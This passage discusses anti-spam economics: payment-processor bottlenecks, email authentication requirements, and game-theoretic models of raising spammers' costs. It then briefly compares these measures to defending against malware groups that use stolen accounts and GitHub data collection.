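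Levchenko and colleagues found an even narrower bottleneck in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They bought goods advertised in spam and found that a few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, imitation luxury goods and software in the study. A spammer can replace a word in seconds, but finding another bank that will accept the business takes much longer. The study showed where pressure would hurt spammers most but didn't measure how much spam that pressure would prevent.

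Authentication made it harder to impersonate other senders, because it lets a mail provider check whether a message comes from the domain it names. Google and Yahoo began to require it from bulk senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail service in 2025. Authentication also makes a sender's reputation more informative, since other people can't easily send mail under that sender's name. It doesn't show that the sender is honest, because a spammer can authenticate their own domain or use a stolen account.

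Providers used all these defences together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The models support measures that raise the spammer's costs. Reshef and Solan found that making spam more expensive to send always reduces the total amount of spam, while better filters may not. In *A Game-Theoretic Investigation of the Effect of Human Interactive Proofs*, Vassilakis, Androutsopoulos and Magirou (2007) extended their earlier model to include tests that are easy for people and hard for programs. They concluded that making such tests widely available would reduce spam and make email more useful to honest users.

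Attackers can replace the trigger text in malware with almost no effort, much as spammers reword their messages. They have more trouble replacing a stolen publisher account that has a good reputation, or the place where they collect stolen data. The Hades attackers collected stolen data in a GitHub account, so closing that account might have hurt them more than a rule that matched their comment.

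Defenders have no close equivalent here to putting pressure on payments. A thief can use a stolen access key directly, without needing a bank to accept card payments, and UAC-0099 was not selling anything to its target in Ukraine.
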